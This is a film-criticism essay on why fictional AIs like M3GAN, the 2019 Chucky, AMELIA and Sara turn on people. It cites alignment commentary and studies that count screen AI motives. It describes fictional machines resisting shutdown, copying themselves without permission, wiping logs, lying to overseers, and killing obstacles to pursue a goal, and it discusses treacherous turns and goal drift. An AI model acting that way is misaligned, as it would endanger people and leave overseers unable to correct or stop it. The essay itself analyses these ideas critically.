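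The deaths of David and Kurt are harder to explain, because they don't do much for Cady. M3GAN only needed to leave the building, and two dead men in an elevator were bound to bring the police, even though she had supplied a culprit. Her dance down the corridor towards David, the film's most famous moment, helps her kill him. In /Film's *M3GAN Director Gerard Johnstone On A.I., The Future Of The Series*, Johnstone says the dance was meant to distract David while she got close to a guillotine blade.

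### "I have a new primary user now"

Cady walks in while M3GAN is overpowering Gemma. M3GAN appeals to her gently, and Inverse writes that Cady seems for a split second about to side with the doll. But she picks up Bruce's gloves and has him tear M3GAN in half. The top half goes after Cady. In the exchange recorded in Movie Mistakes' *M3gan*, M3GAN calls Cady an ungrateful little bitch, Cady tells her to turn off, and M3GAN replies that this won't work any more because "I have a new primary user now: me." Gemma exposes the chip in M3GAN's head, and Cady stabs it with a screwdriver.

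M3GAN stopped obeying some time before she says this line, although it sounds like an awakening. She had already woken herself up in the laboratory. Critics disagree about what has changed. /Film's *M3GAN Ending Explained* says she follows her directive to the end, while Looper's *The Ending Of M3GAN Explained* says she stops being dedicated to it at the very end.

M3GAN could be lying. She has wiped her logs and faked phone calls, and when Gemma tried to add herself as a second primary user, M3GAN said the change had worked and then carried on as if it hadn't. If she is lying again, her goal may be unchanged, and she may be trying to stop Cady from repeating the command. But if she still wanted to spare Cady's feelings, she could have told a gentler lie.

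Even if the line is true, it doesn't fully explain M3GAN's behavior. Being the primary user might determine whose commands she accepts, which would explain why she ignores "turn off". But Gemma ordered her to protect Cady by name, not the primary user. Changing the user would leave that order in place, so something must also have happened to the goal for M3GAN to attack Cady.

*Goal drift* is a change over time in what a system pursues. In M3GAN's case, staying switched on would have begun as an instrumental goal, useful for protecting Cady, and then come to matter for its own sake. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacking Cady raises M3GAN's chance of surviving the night from 10% to 60% and cuts Cady's chance of escaping unhurt from 95% to 50%. If M3GAN cares only about Cady, giving up scores 0.95 and attacking scores 0.50, so she gives up. If she also gives her own survival a weight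 *w*, giving up scores 0.95 + 0.1*w* and attacking scores 0.50 + 0.6*w*. She then attacks only if *w* is above 0.9, so the drift would have to continue until her survival mattered to her almost as much as Cady's safety.

M3GAN would have had no good reason to choose that change. By her original score, a doll with so large a *w* is a danger to Cady, and she is clever enough to see it. It is more believable that she drifted as she learned. Gemma advertises her as being on "a constant quest for self-improvement", and she learns more about resisting from each attempt to stop her. But the film shows little of this drift. M3GAN goes from coaxing Cady to attacking her within moments, and only Cady having her torn in half comes in between, so to many viewers the attack will look more like rage than drift.

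Or the script may simply have dropped its own logic because a killer-doll film needs a big finish.

### Aaronson and Mowshowitz

In *Movie Review*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, preferred the last of these readings. He thought the first 80% or so of the film was one of the best films about AI he had seen, and at least as good a safety fable as *2001*. He liked that M3GAN becomes brilliant at empathy and caretaking, where most screen machines fail to understand emotion. He also liked that she kills only to carry out her mission and that her objective "can't be ignored for narrative convenience". He wrote that the last 20% abandons all this when she tries to kill nearly everyone in sight. He imagined the writers reluctantly giving the focus groups the senseless killing spree they had asked for.

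He was joking, but commercial pressure in fact made M3GAN's killing spree smaller. In the Los Angeles Times' *The writer behind ‘M3GAN’ on its bonkers horror* (2023), Cooper says that M3GAN killed more people in her script than in the film, including some whom the producer, James Wan, wanted to keep alive. In Far Out's *‘M3GAN’ writer Akela Cooper discusses TikTok, AI and B-movies*, she says the trailer became a hit with teenagers, so the studio cut gory scenes to get a rating that would let them in.

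Aaronson also called M3GAN's murders a "trivially fixable alignment failure", though he stressed that he didn't think alignment in general was easy. He argued that an AI able to follow Cady's wishes and look after her so well could surely also grasp Asimov's First Law and understand that not harming people comes before obeying them. He found the film's explanation for the disaster, that Gemma hadn't had time to install the right safety modules, faintly ludicrous.

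The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the film after reading the review and wrote a much longer one. He thought M3GAN's rules were already ranked: she must first protect Cady, then obey Gemma. Since nearly everything Gemma does affects Cady, the first rule can always override the second, leaving M3GAN with effectively no duty to obey. He didn't think that adding a ban on harm, whether above or below the order to protect Cady, would solve the problem.

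Each is partly right. If it worked, a ban on harming people that ranked above protecting Cady would have saved Brandon, Celia, David and Kurt. It wouldn't have saved the dog or stopped M3GAN from making Cady dependent on her, and the First Law's clause about inaction would have recreated the problem with VIKI in *I, Robot*. But Aaronson's argument assumes too readily that a machine that understands a rule will follow it, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it may not. M3GAN evidently knows that people object to murder, since she hides a body, wipes her recordings and frames Kurt.

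Some precautions don't depend on what M3GAN cares about. Aaronson wondered why nobody takes out her battery. A reader of his blog pointed out that there is no good reason to give a household robot limbs that can throw adults across a room. Gemma, by contrast, boasts of the doll's titanium core.

Mowshowitz's more interesting claim was that the film's characters face easy versions of several hard problems and still fail. The main one is corrigibility. M3GAN at first turns off when told to, then argues, then evades the command, then overrides it, and only then becomes violent, so Gemma gets several warnings while the doll is still weak enough to stop. A more strategic machine would behave perfectly until nobody could stop it, which AI researchers call a *treacherous turn*. M3GAN instead deals with each threat to Cady as it comes up, even though amassing money and power first would protect the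 girl better in the long run.

The commercial race is just as mild. Gemma has no rival, and no other company seems close to building anything similar, but Funki still hurries because David is eager to beat Hasbro. There is hardly any oversight. One of Gemma's assistants says they took every possible precaution, but Mowshowitz could find none, and by then they have connected a suspected murderer to the company network. He worried that audiences would conclude that a little effort would have been enough, which is a fair worry because the film never shows a careful team failing. The film supports only the modest point that people can miss obvious warnings when their jobs depend on a product. It leaves open how hard the problem would be for people who tried to solve it.

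Mowshowitz then offered a reading that would rescue the ending, though he admitted the film-makers probably hadn't intended it. In his reading, once Gemma knows about the murders, M3GAN is going to lose Cady, and Cady will suffer. M3GAN first tries to avoid this by crippling Gemma. When Cady won't accept that, the least harmful course left is to make Cady stop loving her. So M3GAN insults Cady, claims to serve only herself and fights without putting anyone in real danger, and Cady and her aunt end up as a family. In his boldest version, M3GAN has planned everything, including the murders and getting caught.

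In an update to his review, Aaronson compared the theory to Talmudic exegesis and said that someone with enough effort and cleverness could do it "no matter what was shown in the movie". He was right, because the same theory would have explained a tender goodbye at least as well, so M3GAN's cruelty to Cady is no evidence for it. The plan is also a strange way to protect a child's feelings, since it requires a girl who has just lost both parents to drive a screwdriver into her best friend's head, when M3GAN could have let Gemma switch her off.

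Dan Staley, another of the blog's readers, asked whether Aaronson's answer had a more troubling implication: if a clever person can present any action as service to an objective, a real AI might do the same and so do anything at all. That depends on how the AI decides. A system that really compares its options and takes the best would attack Cady only if that served its objective better than every alternative. A system that acts first and finds a justification afterwards, as people often do, could do almost anything. In that case, Gemma could predict very little about what M3GAN would do from knowing M3GAN's order.

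### Trained for one thing, pursuing another

Both reviewers mostly treat Gemma's order as M3GAN's goal. Yair Halberstadt, a third reader of Aaronson's blog, raised the problem that a trained system may not pursue its training objective, which Soares had compared to natural selection. Developers use the objective to score a neural network's output and adjust the network so that its next output scores better, but the network usually has no access to the objective.

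Halberstadt gave the example of a network that learns to walk a figure towards a target. During training, the target is always to the figure's right. If the target is then moved to the left, the figure still walks right, because the network learned to go right, which looked the same in training as learning to approach the target. Such a network may not have a goal in any strong sense, only habits like "go right" and "stop at the target". Researchers call choosing a good training objective *outer alignment*, and getting the system to pursue it *inner alignment*.

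M3GAN could have gone wrong in the same way. In her early weeks at Gemma's house, protecting Cady and staying at Cady's side call for nearly the same behavior. A doll that had learned only to stay with Cady would comfort her, drive off the dog and the bully, and resent the therapist, just as M3GAN does. The two goals would lead to different behavior when somebody tried to separate them. A doll that wanted only to stay would then fight Cole, Gemma and finally Cady, who by that point is also trying to get rid of her. On this reading, M3GAN's goal doesn't have to drift during the film, because it was never quite to protect Cady.

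This explains the ending better than the order does, though it is nearly as flexible as Mowshowitz's rescue, and nothing in the plot confirms it. It matters more for how Gemma could fix M3GAN. If the order was at fault, she needs to word it better. If the goal drifted, she needs to check on it regularly. If training instilled something else from the start, rewording the order might change nothing, and adding Asimov's First Law might not help either. Aaronson replied to Halberstadt that he knew all this and had meant only that something like reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, must have given M3GAN "the excellent appearance" of pursuing an objective. But Gemma also had only that appearance to go on, and it held up until M3GAN met a situation that its training hadn't covered.

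Training might also account for M3GAN's taunts, in which Aaronson could see no purpose. She learned from recordings that Funki's toy pets had made in children's homes. Mowshowitz suggests that she gloats because people, especially children at play, gloat in such situations. If so, she may have picked up "ungrateful" from a quarrel between a parent and a child, in which case the word is poor evidence that she holds a grudge.

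Aaronson wondered how far the recent boom in language models had influenced the script. Cooper told the Los Angeles Times in January 2023 that she had written it five years earlier, so the boom probably had little influence, at least at first. Johnstone later took advice from consultants. He told /Film that one of them, Peter Abell, had been involved with ChatGPT and described algorithms that could hold a conversation much as M3GAN does.

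### What the film-makers intended

The makers of *M3GAN* have described her motive fairly consistently. Asked what drives her in Creative Screenwriting's *If Something Is Broken, You Throw It Away. You Don’t Fix It*, Cooper answered "Her programming" and added that there was a sympathetic angle to her. The Writing Studio's *M3GAN* quotes Cooper as saying that Wan wanted the killings to result from a decision Gemma made. Cooper explained that this was worse for Gemma, since the doll takes literally her order to keep Cady safe whatever the cost. In /Film's *James Wan On Fun Horror, The Dangers Of Technological Dependency*, Wan describes a machine programmed to take care of someone and says the story is about how far she goes. The filmmakers therefore intended the objective to be misspecified.

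In interviews for the 2025 sequel, Johnstone made the strongest claim that M3GAN was following her programming. Gray's *Director Gerard Johnstone on embracing a more ambitious tone for M3GAN 2.0* quotes him as saying that he took care not to have her do anything that felt just malicious. She did what she was programmed to do, he said, "and I never betrayed that". He told Creative Screenwriting's *Megan Impossible* that everything she did served her primary objective. He was then promoting a film in which audiences were supposed to root for her. Around the first film's release he was less protective of her, and The Writing Studio quotes him comparing her to an "A.I. anti-Christ" and citing *The Omen*.

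None of them set out mainly to make a film about objectives. Johnstone told Daily Dead that it was an allegory about bringing up children among new devices, and in Rue Morgue's *Director Gerard Johnstone on bringing “M3GAN” to life* he complained about an industry that moves fast and breaks things, doing damage before anyone has studied it. Cooper's lesson was that "you can't pawn off human beings onto technology". Gemma's careless order is part of that story. M3GAN tells Gemma that she gave her only a learning module and hoped she would figure things out, and Cady could make much the same complaint.

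The allegory may be the best explanation for the attack on Cady. Gemma has to come home and be a parent, and Cady has to let her, which means giving up the doll. The /Film article on the ending points out that Bruce can't act without a person in the gloves, so Cady has to defeat M3GAN herself instead of leaving it to another machine. If M3GAN had stayed loyal to the end, Cady would have been destroying a friend who loved her, and the audience might have wished she hadn't. Johnstone's claim that he never betrayed M3GAN's programming holds up reasonably well until Cady puts on the gloves, but after that it needs an explanation like the one Mowshowitz invented for him.

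## Sequels and remakes that changed the motive: M3GAN 2.0, Soulm8te and Child's Play

A remake or sequel can keep a familiar machine and change its motive. The 2019 remake of *Child's Play* turned a vengeful doll into something close to an indifferent optimizer. *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) made the opposite change, giving hurt feelings and a conscience to a doll that had been following a badly worded order.

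### Chucky without the murderer

In Tom Holland's *Child's Play* (1988), the doll Chucky has a human murderer's mind, so the film doesn't need to explain why a toy would hate people. A detective shoots the serial killer Charles Lee Ray in a toy shop, and Ray uses a voodoo chant to move his soul into a doll before he dies. He wants revenge on the detective and on the accomplice who abandoned him. He also wants a human body, and the only one he can take belongs to Andy, the boy who owns the doll.

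Lars Klevberg's remake of Child's Play removes the voodoo and the killer's soul from Chucky's origin. Its Chucky is a Buddi, a networked doll that learns from its surroundings and is meant to be its owner's lifelong companion. At the Vietnamese factory where the dolls are made, a supervisor abuses and fires a worker, who switches off one doll's safety protocols and then kills himself. At this point, only the worker has a grievance. He doesn't change the doll's goal, which is to be its owner's friend, but he removes the limits on how it can pursue that goal.

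Chucky, the doll, badly misjudges how to please his owner, Andy, a lonely boy who has just moved to an apartment in Chicago. When the family cat scratches Andy, Chucky kills it. When Andy wishes his mother's boyfriend, Shane, would disappear, Chucky kills Shane and brings Andy the skin of Shane's face as a present. Chucky had watched Andy and his friends laugh at *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre 2*, and had apparently learned that they enjoy violence like this.

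Being someone's best friend is a dangerous goal for a machine because it can be achieved by getting rid of the person's other friends. Suppose, with invented figures, that Andy spends 10 hours a week with Chucky and 40 with other people, and that Chucky's score is his share of that time, 20%. By being better company, Chucky might take five hours from the others and reach 30%. Killing everyone else would bring him to 100%, even if Andy were terrified and spent only one hour a week with him. This would explain why Chucky kills Doreen, a kind neighbor who has befriended Andy.

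The remake returns to malice as a motive after Andy and his friends disable Chucky and throw him in the garbage. An electrician repairs Chucky, who then kills him. The man might otherwise have kept him from Andy. Taking Andy's mother hostage also serves Chucky's goal, since it brings Andy back. But Chucky also takes over a shopping mall and sets other Buddi dolls on customers Andy has never met, who are neither rivals nor obstacles. He now behaves like a rejected friend taking his anger out on everyone. In the last scene, a recalled doll's eyes flicker red in a storeroom and it smiles. The smile can't be a trick to win anyone over, because nobody is there to see it.

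The remake changed Chucky's motive, but the original character, a doll possessed by a murderer's soul, continued in a television series. Don Mancini, who created the franchise, turned down an executive producer's credit on the remake and made the series instead.

### M3GAN as a better optimizer

Gerard Johnstone wrote and directed *M3GAN 2.0*, which takes place two years after *M3GAN*. Gemma and Christian, a cybersecurity expert, campaign for AI regulation. M3GAN has survived as a backup in Gemma's smart home. When a military android called AMELIA, built from M3GAN's stolen code, starts killing everyone involved in its creation, M3GAN offers to help in return for a new body.

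For the first half of the film, M3GAN is a more convincing optimizer than she was in *M3GAN*, where she dealt with each threat to Cady as it came up. This time she has planned ahead, using credit fraud to pay for a bunker under the house and stocking it with food and clothes. She shuts Cady and the adults inside because she sees no other future in which Cady stays safe. Gemma calls the bunker a prison. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)*, Cady asks who will protect everyone above ground, and M3GAN answers that they are "not my concern".

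Christian tells Cady about an AI that is asked to make as many paper clips as possible and destroys the world to do it. He calls this instrumental convergence, though that only partly explains why such a goal could be deadly. He says M3GAN was "just a machine trying to achieve an objective" and that her bond with Cady only served a reward function.

M3GAN gives Gemma's colleague Cole a similar explanation for strangling him. She says her programming counted only what concerned her primary user, so he and Tess didn't matter. The film's back story also includes a service robot from 1984 that gassed its owners because that was the best way to keep up with its tasks.

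### M3GAN apologises

In the bunker, Cady asks whether she is supposed to forget that M3GAN tried to kill her aunt. M3GAN replies that there is no excuse for that or for the way she spoke to Cady, and that she supposes she "felt hurt". The end of the first film left her motive open, but by her own account here, she turned on the family because she was upset, not because of her order or because her goal had drifted. Cady then asks her to help stop AMELIA because it is right and not because of her programming, and M3GAN agrees.

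TIME compares this redemption to *Terminator 2*, and Johnstone accepted the comparison in an interview with Gingold (2025), *Gerard Johnstone on exploring AI, keeping things practical and more*. But the two machines change sides for different reasons. The Terminator protects John Connor because the resistance reprogrammed it. Gemma's team fits M3GAN with an inhibitor to stop her murdering people, but nobody rewrites her goal. Viewers are meant to believe that she has improved morally.

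M3GAN's actions don't prove that she has a conscience. AMELIA eventually plans to wipe out humanity, including Cady, so M3GAN would fight just as hard if she cared only about Cady. She seems to sacrifice herself at the end, but she has left another backup on Gemma's computer. Her decision to let Cady leave the bunker is better evidence of a conscience, because she had said Cady would be safe only there. But she may have changed her mind about that once Gemma's team agreed to build her a body that could fight AMELIA.

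Johnstone told Creative Screenwriting that he didn't want M3GAN to become fully self-aware and that her programming still drives her. But in the same interview he described Gemma's attempt to kill her as a betrayal from M3GAN's point of view, which gives her a grievance as well. Audience reaction gave him a simpler reason to redeem her. He told Gray that after the first film's premiere, people admitted they had been rooting for her, and he felt everyone wanted to give her a second chance.

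### AMELIA's two awakenings

AMELIA's motive changes twice. In the opening scene, the army sends her to rescue a kidnapped scientist, but she shoots him. When her controllers tell her to confirm her objective, she says that would spoil the surprise. She appears to have woken up and stopped obeying. Gemma assumes this too, and tells the colonel in charge that AMELIA has "figured out she doesn't have to" follow orders.

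Christian has been controlling AMELIA all along. She is a drone with no mind of her own, and he has staged her rebellion to frighten the G20 governments into removing AI from the world economy. Her supposed awakening is his cover story, and he needs no evidence for it because the people around him already expect a dangerous machine to become conscious and rebel.

The cover story comes true after Cady and Cole turn AMELIA against Christian. She is heavily damaged, and when she reboots she really is self-aware. She kills Christian. To exterminate humanity, she merges with the 1984 robot's motherboard, which has been growing more intelligent in isolation for decades. Johnstone told Creative Screenwriting that AMELIA is what M3GAN could have become with a different upbringing. He said she wants a family but has learned only distrust and violence.

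The danger in *M3GAN* came from what Gemma asked for, while in the sequel it depends much more on how people treat the machine. Johnstone compares AI to a child that its makers should raise rather than train like a dog. But children are born with a human need for affection and approval, which parents can build on, and a machine may have no such need. The comparison also makes Gemma's original mistake look like neglect. She did neglect M3GAN, but the same order could have led M3GAN to kill the neighbor even if Gemma had doted on her.

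Christian's role also weakens the first film's idea. He describes M3GAN as a machine pursuing an objective, which fits most of what she did in *M3GAN*, but he is a liar who wants to enslave Gemma with a brain implant. Viewers who reject his scheme may reject his explanation too.

### Cooperation or control

At the end of *M3GAN 2.0*, Gemma urges Congress to regulate AI so that people can cooperate with it instead of controlling it. Critics disliked this message. Looper's *M3GAN 2.0 Review* called the film "pro-AI propaganda", and Substream Magazine (2025) complained that it spends most of its running time on reasons to fear independent robots, then becomes an advertisement for getting along with them. BMJ's *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a commentary on AI ethics, was more favorable, calling the film a useful case study of how robots and humans might develop together.

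Gemma could reasonably cooperate with M3GAN as she is in the final scenes, when she has apparently learned to care about other people, but not as she is in the bunker, when she would cooperate only as long as doing so kept Cady safe. Gemma can't easily tell which motive M3GAN has. Early in the film she puts M3GAN in a small, harmless robot with no internet connection and promises an upgrade if she proves trustworthy. That is a sensible precaution, but it can't rule out a treacherous turn, in which M3GAN behaves well only until she gets the upgrade.

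The plot also depends on the control that Gemma plays down in her speech. At the end, the characters stop AMELIA by force rather than by reasoning with her. M3GAN grapples with her, and Gemma sets off an electromagnetic pulse built into M3GAN's arm, which destroys both bodies. The final reveal of M3GAN's backup is meant to be good news, but it also means that she copied herself without permission and that Gemma still can't be sure of switching her off.

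### What the receipts can't show

*M3GAN* took $181.8 million worldwide, and *M3GAN 2.0* took $39.1 million. Audiences may prefer a doll who kills to protect a child to one who repents. Jason Blum, who produced both films, gave some support to this explanation. In TheWrap's *Jason Blum Gets Candid on Why He Thinks ‘M3GAN 2.0’ Failed*, he says the studio treated M3GAN like Superman and thought it could do anything to her, including turn her "from a bad guy into a good guy".

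Blum's list also included changing M3GAN's appearance and the film's genre, moving the release to summer, and rushing a director who needs time. According to Film Stories' *M3GAN 2.0*, he also thought there was too much horror on the market, and the racing film *F1* opened the same weekend with just over $55 million in the United States. The two *M3GAN* films differed in at least half a dozen ways, so their box-office totals can't show how much any one difference mattered.

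The timing also counts against blaming the changed motives for the sequel's weak opening. It made $10.2 million in its American opening, about a third of the first film's $30.4 million, but most of those early viewers hadn't yet seen M3GAN apologise or AMELIA wake up when they bought their tickets. Audiences gave the sequel a B+ in CinemaScore's exit polls, slightly better than the B for *M3GAN*. They may have been mostly fans, so the grade doesn't show that people prefer remorse, but it suggests that remorse didn't put them off.

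The remake of *Child's Play* is another reason for caution about explaining box office by the machine's motive. Its doll is much closer to an optimizer than the M3GAN of the sequel, yet the film earned $44.9 million, not much more than *M3GAN 2.0*, though it opened against *Toy Story 4*. A fair test would show similar audiences two versions of one film that differed only in the machine's reasons.

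### Sara in *Soulm8te*

Kate Dolan's spin-off *Soulm8te* lost its cinema release because *M3GAN 2.0* failed, and Universal put it out on video on demand in August 2026. Hillis (2026), in *New Release Review*, writes that the studio scrubbed any connections to *M3GAN*, but Dolan says in TheWrap's *How ‘SOULM8TE’ Director Kate Dolan Rescued Her ‘M3GAN’ Spinoff From Studio Purgatory* that nobody cut any references and that the film was always meant to stand alone.

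In *Soulm8te*, David, a widowed engineer, tests a companion android for his employer and names her Sara. He finds her too submissive and rewrites her code. The A.V. Club's *M3GAN gets its own shallow Companion piece with Soulm8te* quotes the key line, "push back instead of appease = true". Like the factory worker in *Child's Play*, David removes a safeguard, though he does it because he is lonely. He also gives Sara wants of her own, which the worker didn't give Chucky. Hillis describes the result as something close to human emotion, including jealousy and rage.

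The A.V. Club begins its review with the paper-clip thought experiment, and some of Sara's behavior fits it. She kills a technician who has come to reset her and a manager who might switch her off. In the most literal scene, she puts on the clothes of David's dead wife, takes a neighbor's baby and offers David the family he has lost. But the review also says that her mandate to please David is mostly an excuse for the plot. She attacks his colleague Aubrey as a romantic rival and finally tries to kill David, telling him that she will live forever and find him in another form. Killing him doesn't serve the goal of pleasing him, so by then she is closer to a jealous lover than to an optimizer.

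Dolan explains that Sara starts as an appliance and that trying to be a perfect woman drives her mad. That gives her a grievance against a man who orders her around and then prefers someone else, much like the grievances of the hosts in *Westworld*. Rife (2026), in *Soulm8te*, objects that the film contradicts itself by inviting sympathy for Sara as a woman and then excusing David because she is only a robot with no real feelings. Lily Sullivan's performance doesn't settle whether Sara has feelings, and Certified Forgotten's *‘Soulm8te’ Review* (2026) praises Sullivan for a love song that Sara performs in perfect rhythm with no sign of an inner life.

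## How common each motive is, and why resentment suits drama

Film-makers who change a machine's motive, as Johnstone did with M3GAN, choose from a fairly small set. The table compares fifteen machines by what they want, whether an awakening changes them, what role their victims play and how their stories end.

| Machine | Main goal | Awakening? | Victims | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Batty, *Blade Runner* | To live longer | No | A target (Tyrell) and a means (Sebastian) | He spares Deckard and dies |
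| Agent Smith, *The Matrix* | To leave the simulation | Not shown | Obstacles, whom he also loathes | Neo destroys him |
| The hosts, *Westworld* (series) | Freedom | Yes | Targets | They turn on the guests |
| Ava, *Ex Machina* | To get out | Unclear | An obstacle (Nathan) and a means (Caleb) | She escapes |
| Skynet, *Terminator 2* | To survive | Yes | Obstacles | The heroes destroy the research behind it |
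| HAL 9000, *2001* | To complete the mission | No | Obstacles | Bowman disconnects it |
| Colossus | To prevent war | No | Obstacles | It stays in control |
| VIKI, *I, Robot* | To protect humanity | No | Obstacles | Spooner destroys it |
| The WOPR, *WarGames* | To win | No | By-products, though nobody dies | It learns that nobody can win |
| AUTO, *WALL-E* | To keep the ship away from Earth | No | Obstacles | The captain switches it to manual |
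| Repair robots, *Doctor Who* | To mend the ship | No | Means | They wind down |
| Rick's car, *Rick and Morty* | To keep Summer safe | No | Obstacles | It arranges a peace treaty |
| M3GAN, *M3GAN* | To protect Cady | She seems to claim one | Obstacles, then Cady | Cady destroys her |
| Chucky, *Child's Play* (2019) | To be Andy's best friend | No | Obstacles, then anyone nearby | Andy and his mother destroy him |
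| AMELIA, *M3GAN 2.0* | To exterminate humanity, after she reboots | Faked, then real | Targets | An electromagnetic pulse destroys her |

Only the hosts, Skynet and AMELIA clearly wake up and turn on people as a result. Many more of these stories, at least eight, depend heavily on somebody's power to shut the machine down, or on an equivalent such as Batty's four-year lifespan. Rebels and optimizers both resist shutdown, so the audience can learn little about a machine's motive from seeing it fight for its life.

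It is more surprising that nobody defeats Batty, Ava or the hosts, who have the best reasons to hate people. The machines that get smashed or switched off are mostly the ones following orders.

These fifteen are famous or unusual, so they can't show how common each motive is. For that, somebody has to count.

### Friends and foes

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant, has the largest sample. It uses a model trained to identify the AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them as friends or foes of humanity. AI appears in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films, after rises in the 1980s and the 2010s. It is a villain about half the time, a share that has stayed roughly constant for seventy years.

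This count is a useful check on the idea that screen AI is nearly always hostile. But Agent Smith and HAL both qualify as foes, so it doesn't show whether a machine acts out of resentment or follows orders. A single label also fits some films badly. The article gives *WALL-E* as an example of sympathetic AI, which is a fair description of WALL-E but not of AUTO, the ship's autopilot.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles collected 113 films about robots and AI from IMDb for *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025). They ran 565 pages of synopses through a program that groups passages by shared vocabulary. The largest of the six groups, which they named "antagonist", contains 27.07% of the classified text, and another, named "support", contains 22.11%.

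These figures are shares of text, not of films. The words typical of the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", so a film with a long chase adds more to that group than a film with a quiet murder. *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *2001* all fall in the smallest group, "institution" (8.28%), because of words such as "computer", "Soviet" and "president". Peiro and colleagues then arranged the groups by whether AI appears as an individual or a system, and whether it is for or against humanity, which again leaves out its motive.

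Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, studied 115 fictional AIs, only seven of which first appeared in films. Ninety-three came from novels. They scored each one from 0 to 1 on traits such as friendliness and consciousness, and the scores fell into four clusters:

| Cluster | Number of AIs | Average consciousness | Average friendliness |
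|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike characters | 46 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "Buddies" built into vehicles and tools, such as HAL | 26 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure, such as Skynet | 25 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Conscious machines are therefore normal in this sample, and most are friendly, which fits badly with the idea that fiction treats waking up as the start of a war. However, seven Japanese science fiction experts chose the AIs for variety and impact, and where several were alike, they kept only the original. A vengeful robot that fifty writers had copied might appear just once, so the sample can show the range of fictional AI but not how often each kind appears.

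Osawa and colleagues comment on motive in passing. They write that the simple machines often damage society by being inflexible, and that some buddies go out of control because of dilemmas in their orders, but they don't say how many.

### Lessons and reasons

Noessel came closer to counting motives. In *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts, he went through his list of about 115 films, series and single episodes, and asked what each implied people should do about AI. He arrived at 35 lessons and ranked them by how many titles taught them. One title could teach several. He also averaged the Rotten Tomatoes scores, the percentage of reviews that were favorable, for the titles behind each lesson. These are the lessons that bear most on motive, from *Untold AI*:

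| Lesson | Rank out of 35 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will try to subjugate us | 3 | 68% |
| AI will seek liberation | 6 | 74% |
| AI will be evil | 7 | 64% |
| AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions | 10 | 42% |
| AI will try to eliminate humans | 14 | 55% |
| Humans will be immaterial to AI | 15 | 76% |
| AI will violently defend itself | 16 | 82% |
| AI will be an unreasonable optimizer | 23 | 60% |
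| AI will resist changes to its goals | 25 | 53% |
| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | 52% |

This is the best support for the claim that rebels are common on screen and optimizers are rare. Liberation and plain evil are near the top, while the three lessons that most closely describe an optimizer are all in the bottom half.

The support is weaker than it looks, though. Subjugation is an action rather than a motive, and Colossus and VIKI both subjugate people to carry out an order. The lesson ranked 11th is that machines need human help to learn, and Noessel's example is Rick's car, one of television's clearest optimizers. The posts also give the ranks but not the number of titles behind them, so the gap between 7th and 23rd place could be large or small. Noessel counted every film in a franchise separately, so Skynet has five entries.

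Noessel then compared the lessons with manifestos from groups that think about the future of AI. The lesson about machines subjugating people matched the groups' wish for AI to share human goals and avoid doing what people don't want. Twelve lessons matched nothing in the manifestos, and in a later post of *Untold AI* (2018) he called them pure fiction. The first two are about whether AI systems could be legal persons and what people would owe them, which is the subject of *Blade Runner* and *Westworld*. Noessel thought film-makers should stop telling such stories, or that audiences should at least learn to recognise them as fiction, because human-level AI was still a long way off. That was easier to say in 2018, and his conclusion was too hasty. A question isn't foolish just because the manifestos leave it out, and Fernandez and colleagues later took this one seriously.

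Of these studies, only *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) labels the reasons for what machines do. The researchers had a language model recall moments when a machine made a decision, then tag the reasons for the bad decisions. The tags cover 13,058 moments in 783 works.

| Why the machine decided badly | Frequency |
|---|---|
| It misread its instructions | 14.8% |
| It accepted harm to some for a larger benefit | 14.6% |
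| Its goals clashed | 11.9% |
| It misjudged a risk | 11.3% |
| It reasoned its way to a false belief | 5.9% |
| It was protecting itself | 5.1% |

Neither hatred nor revenge is among the twenty most common reasons. Taken at face value, this means fiction is full of machines that mishandle their orders and has very few that hold a grudge, which is the opposite of what the researchers complain about.

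It shouldn't be taken at face value, because the model worked from memory and made mistakes. The model classified the revolt in *R.U.R.* as a case of misread instructions, although Radius says outright that he wants to be master over people. It also explained a scheme by the hate-filled Daleks as rational calculation rather than "simple malevolence". The wider collection of 824 works includes 95 non-fiction books, among them a standard AI textbook, where an example such as a shopping program is unlikely to involve revenge. The collection also counts small decisions alongside murders, so M3GAN singing along with Cady has its own tag.

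Hatred could also appear under the rarer tags. The twenty most common reasons add up to about 70%. If the percentages are shares of all tags, the other 30% is spread across hundreds of labels, and "revenge", "spite" and "anger" might each account for a few tags.

Skynet is an example of how unreliable the labels are. Noessel calls it evil. In the model's output, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve the planet, an error that Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. According to the films' dialogue, it launches them to protect itself.

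Nobody has directly measured how many of these machines are rebels and how many are optimizers. About half of screen AI is villainous, and Noessel's ranking suggests that stories teach people to expect rebellion more often than a badly chosen goal. That gives some support to the complaint as a claim about what these films teach, but it remains an impression as a claim about what most of the machines want. A proper test would have several people watch a random sample of films with dangerous machines and independently record whether an apology would have stopped each machine.

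### Why a grudge plays well

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an AI with no body. Stat Significant found it boring. The characters spend much of the first hour explaining its plan to each other, and it has none of the charisma of Hans Gruber in *Die Hard*. That is one viewer's opinion, but a villain with no face does create a practical problem. The audience has nothing to look at, and if the villain doesn't talk, other characters have to explain its plans.

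Noessel suggests in *Untold AI* that films have so many robots that look perfectly human partly because casting a person and establishing in a few lines of dialogue that the character is a robot costs less than prosthetics or computer graphics. The actor then needs a reason for what the robot does, and anger or fear of death is far easier to play than a wish to raise the chance of a full cauldron from 0.99 to 0.999.

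A grievance also gives the characters something to talk about. Batty can ask Tyrell for more life, kill him for his answer, and later decide to save Deckard. But when the captain of the *Axiom* shows AUTO a living plant, AUTO calls it irrelevant, and the captain can only fight it.

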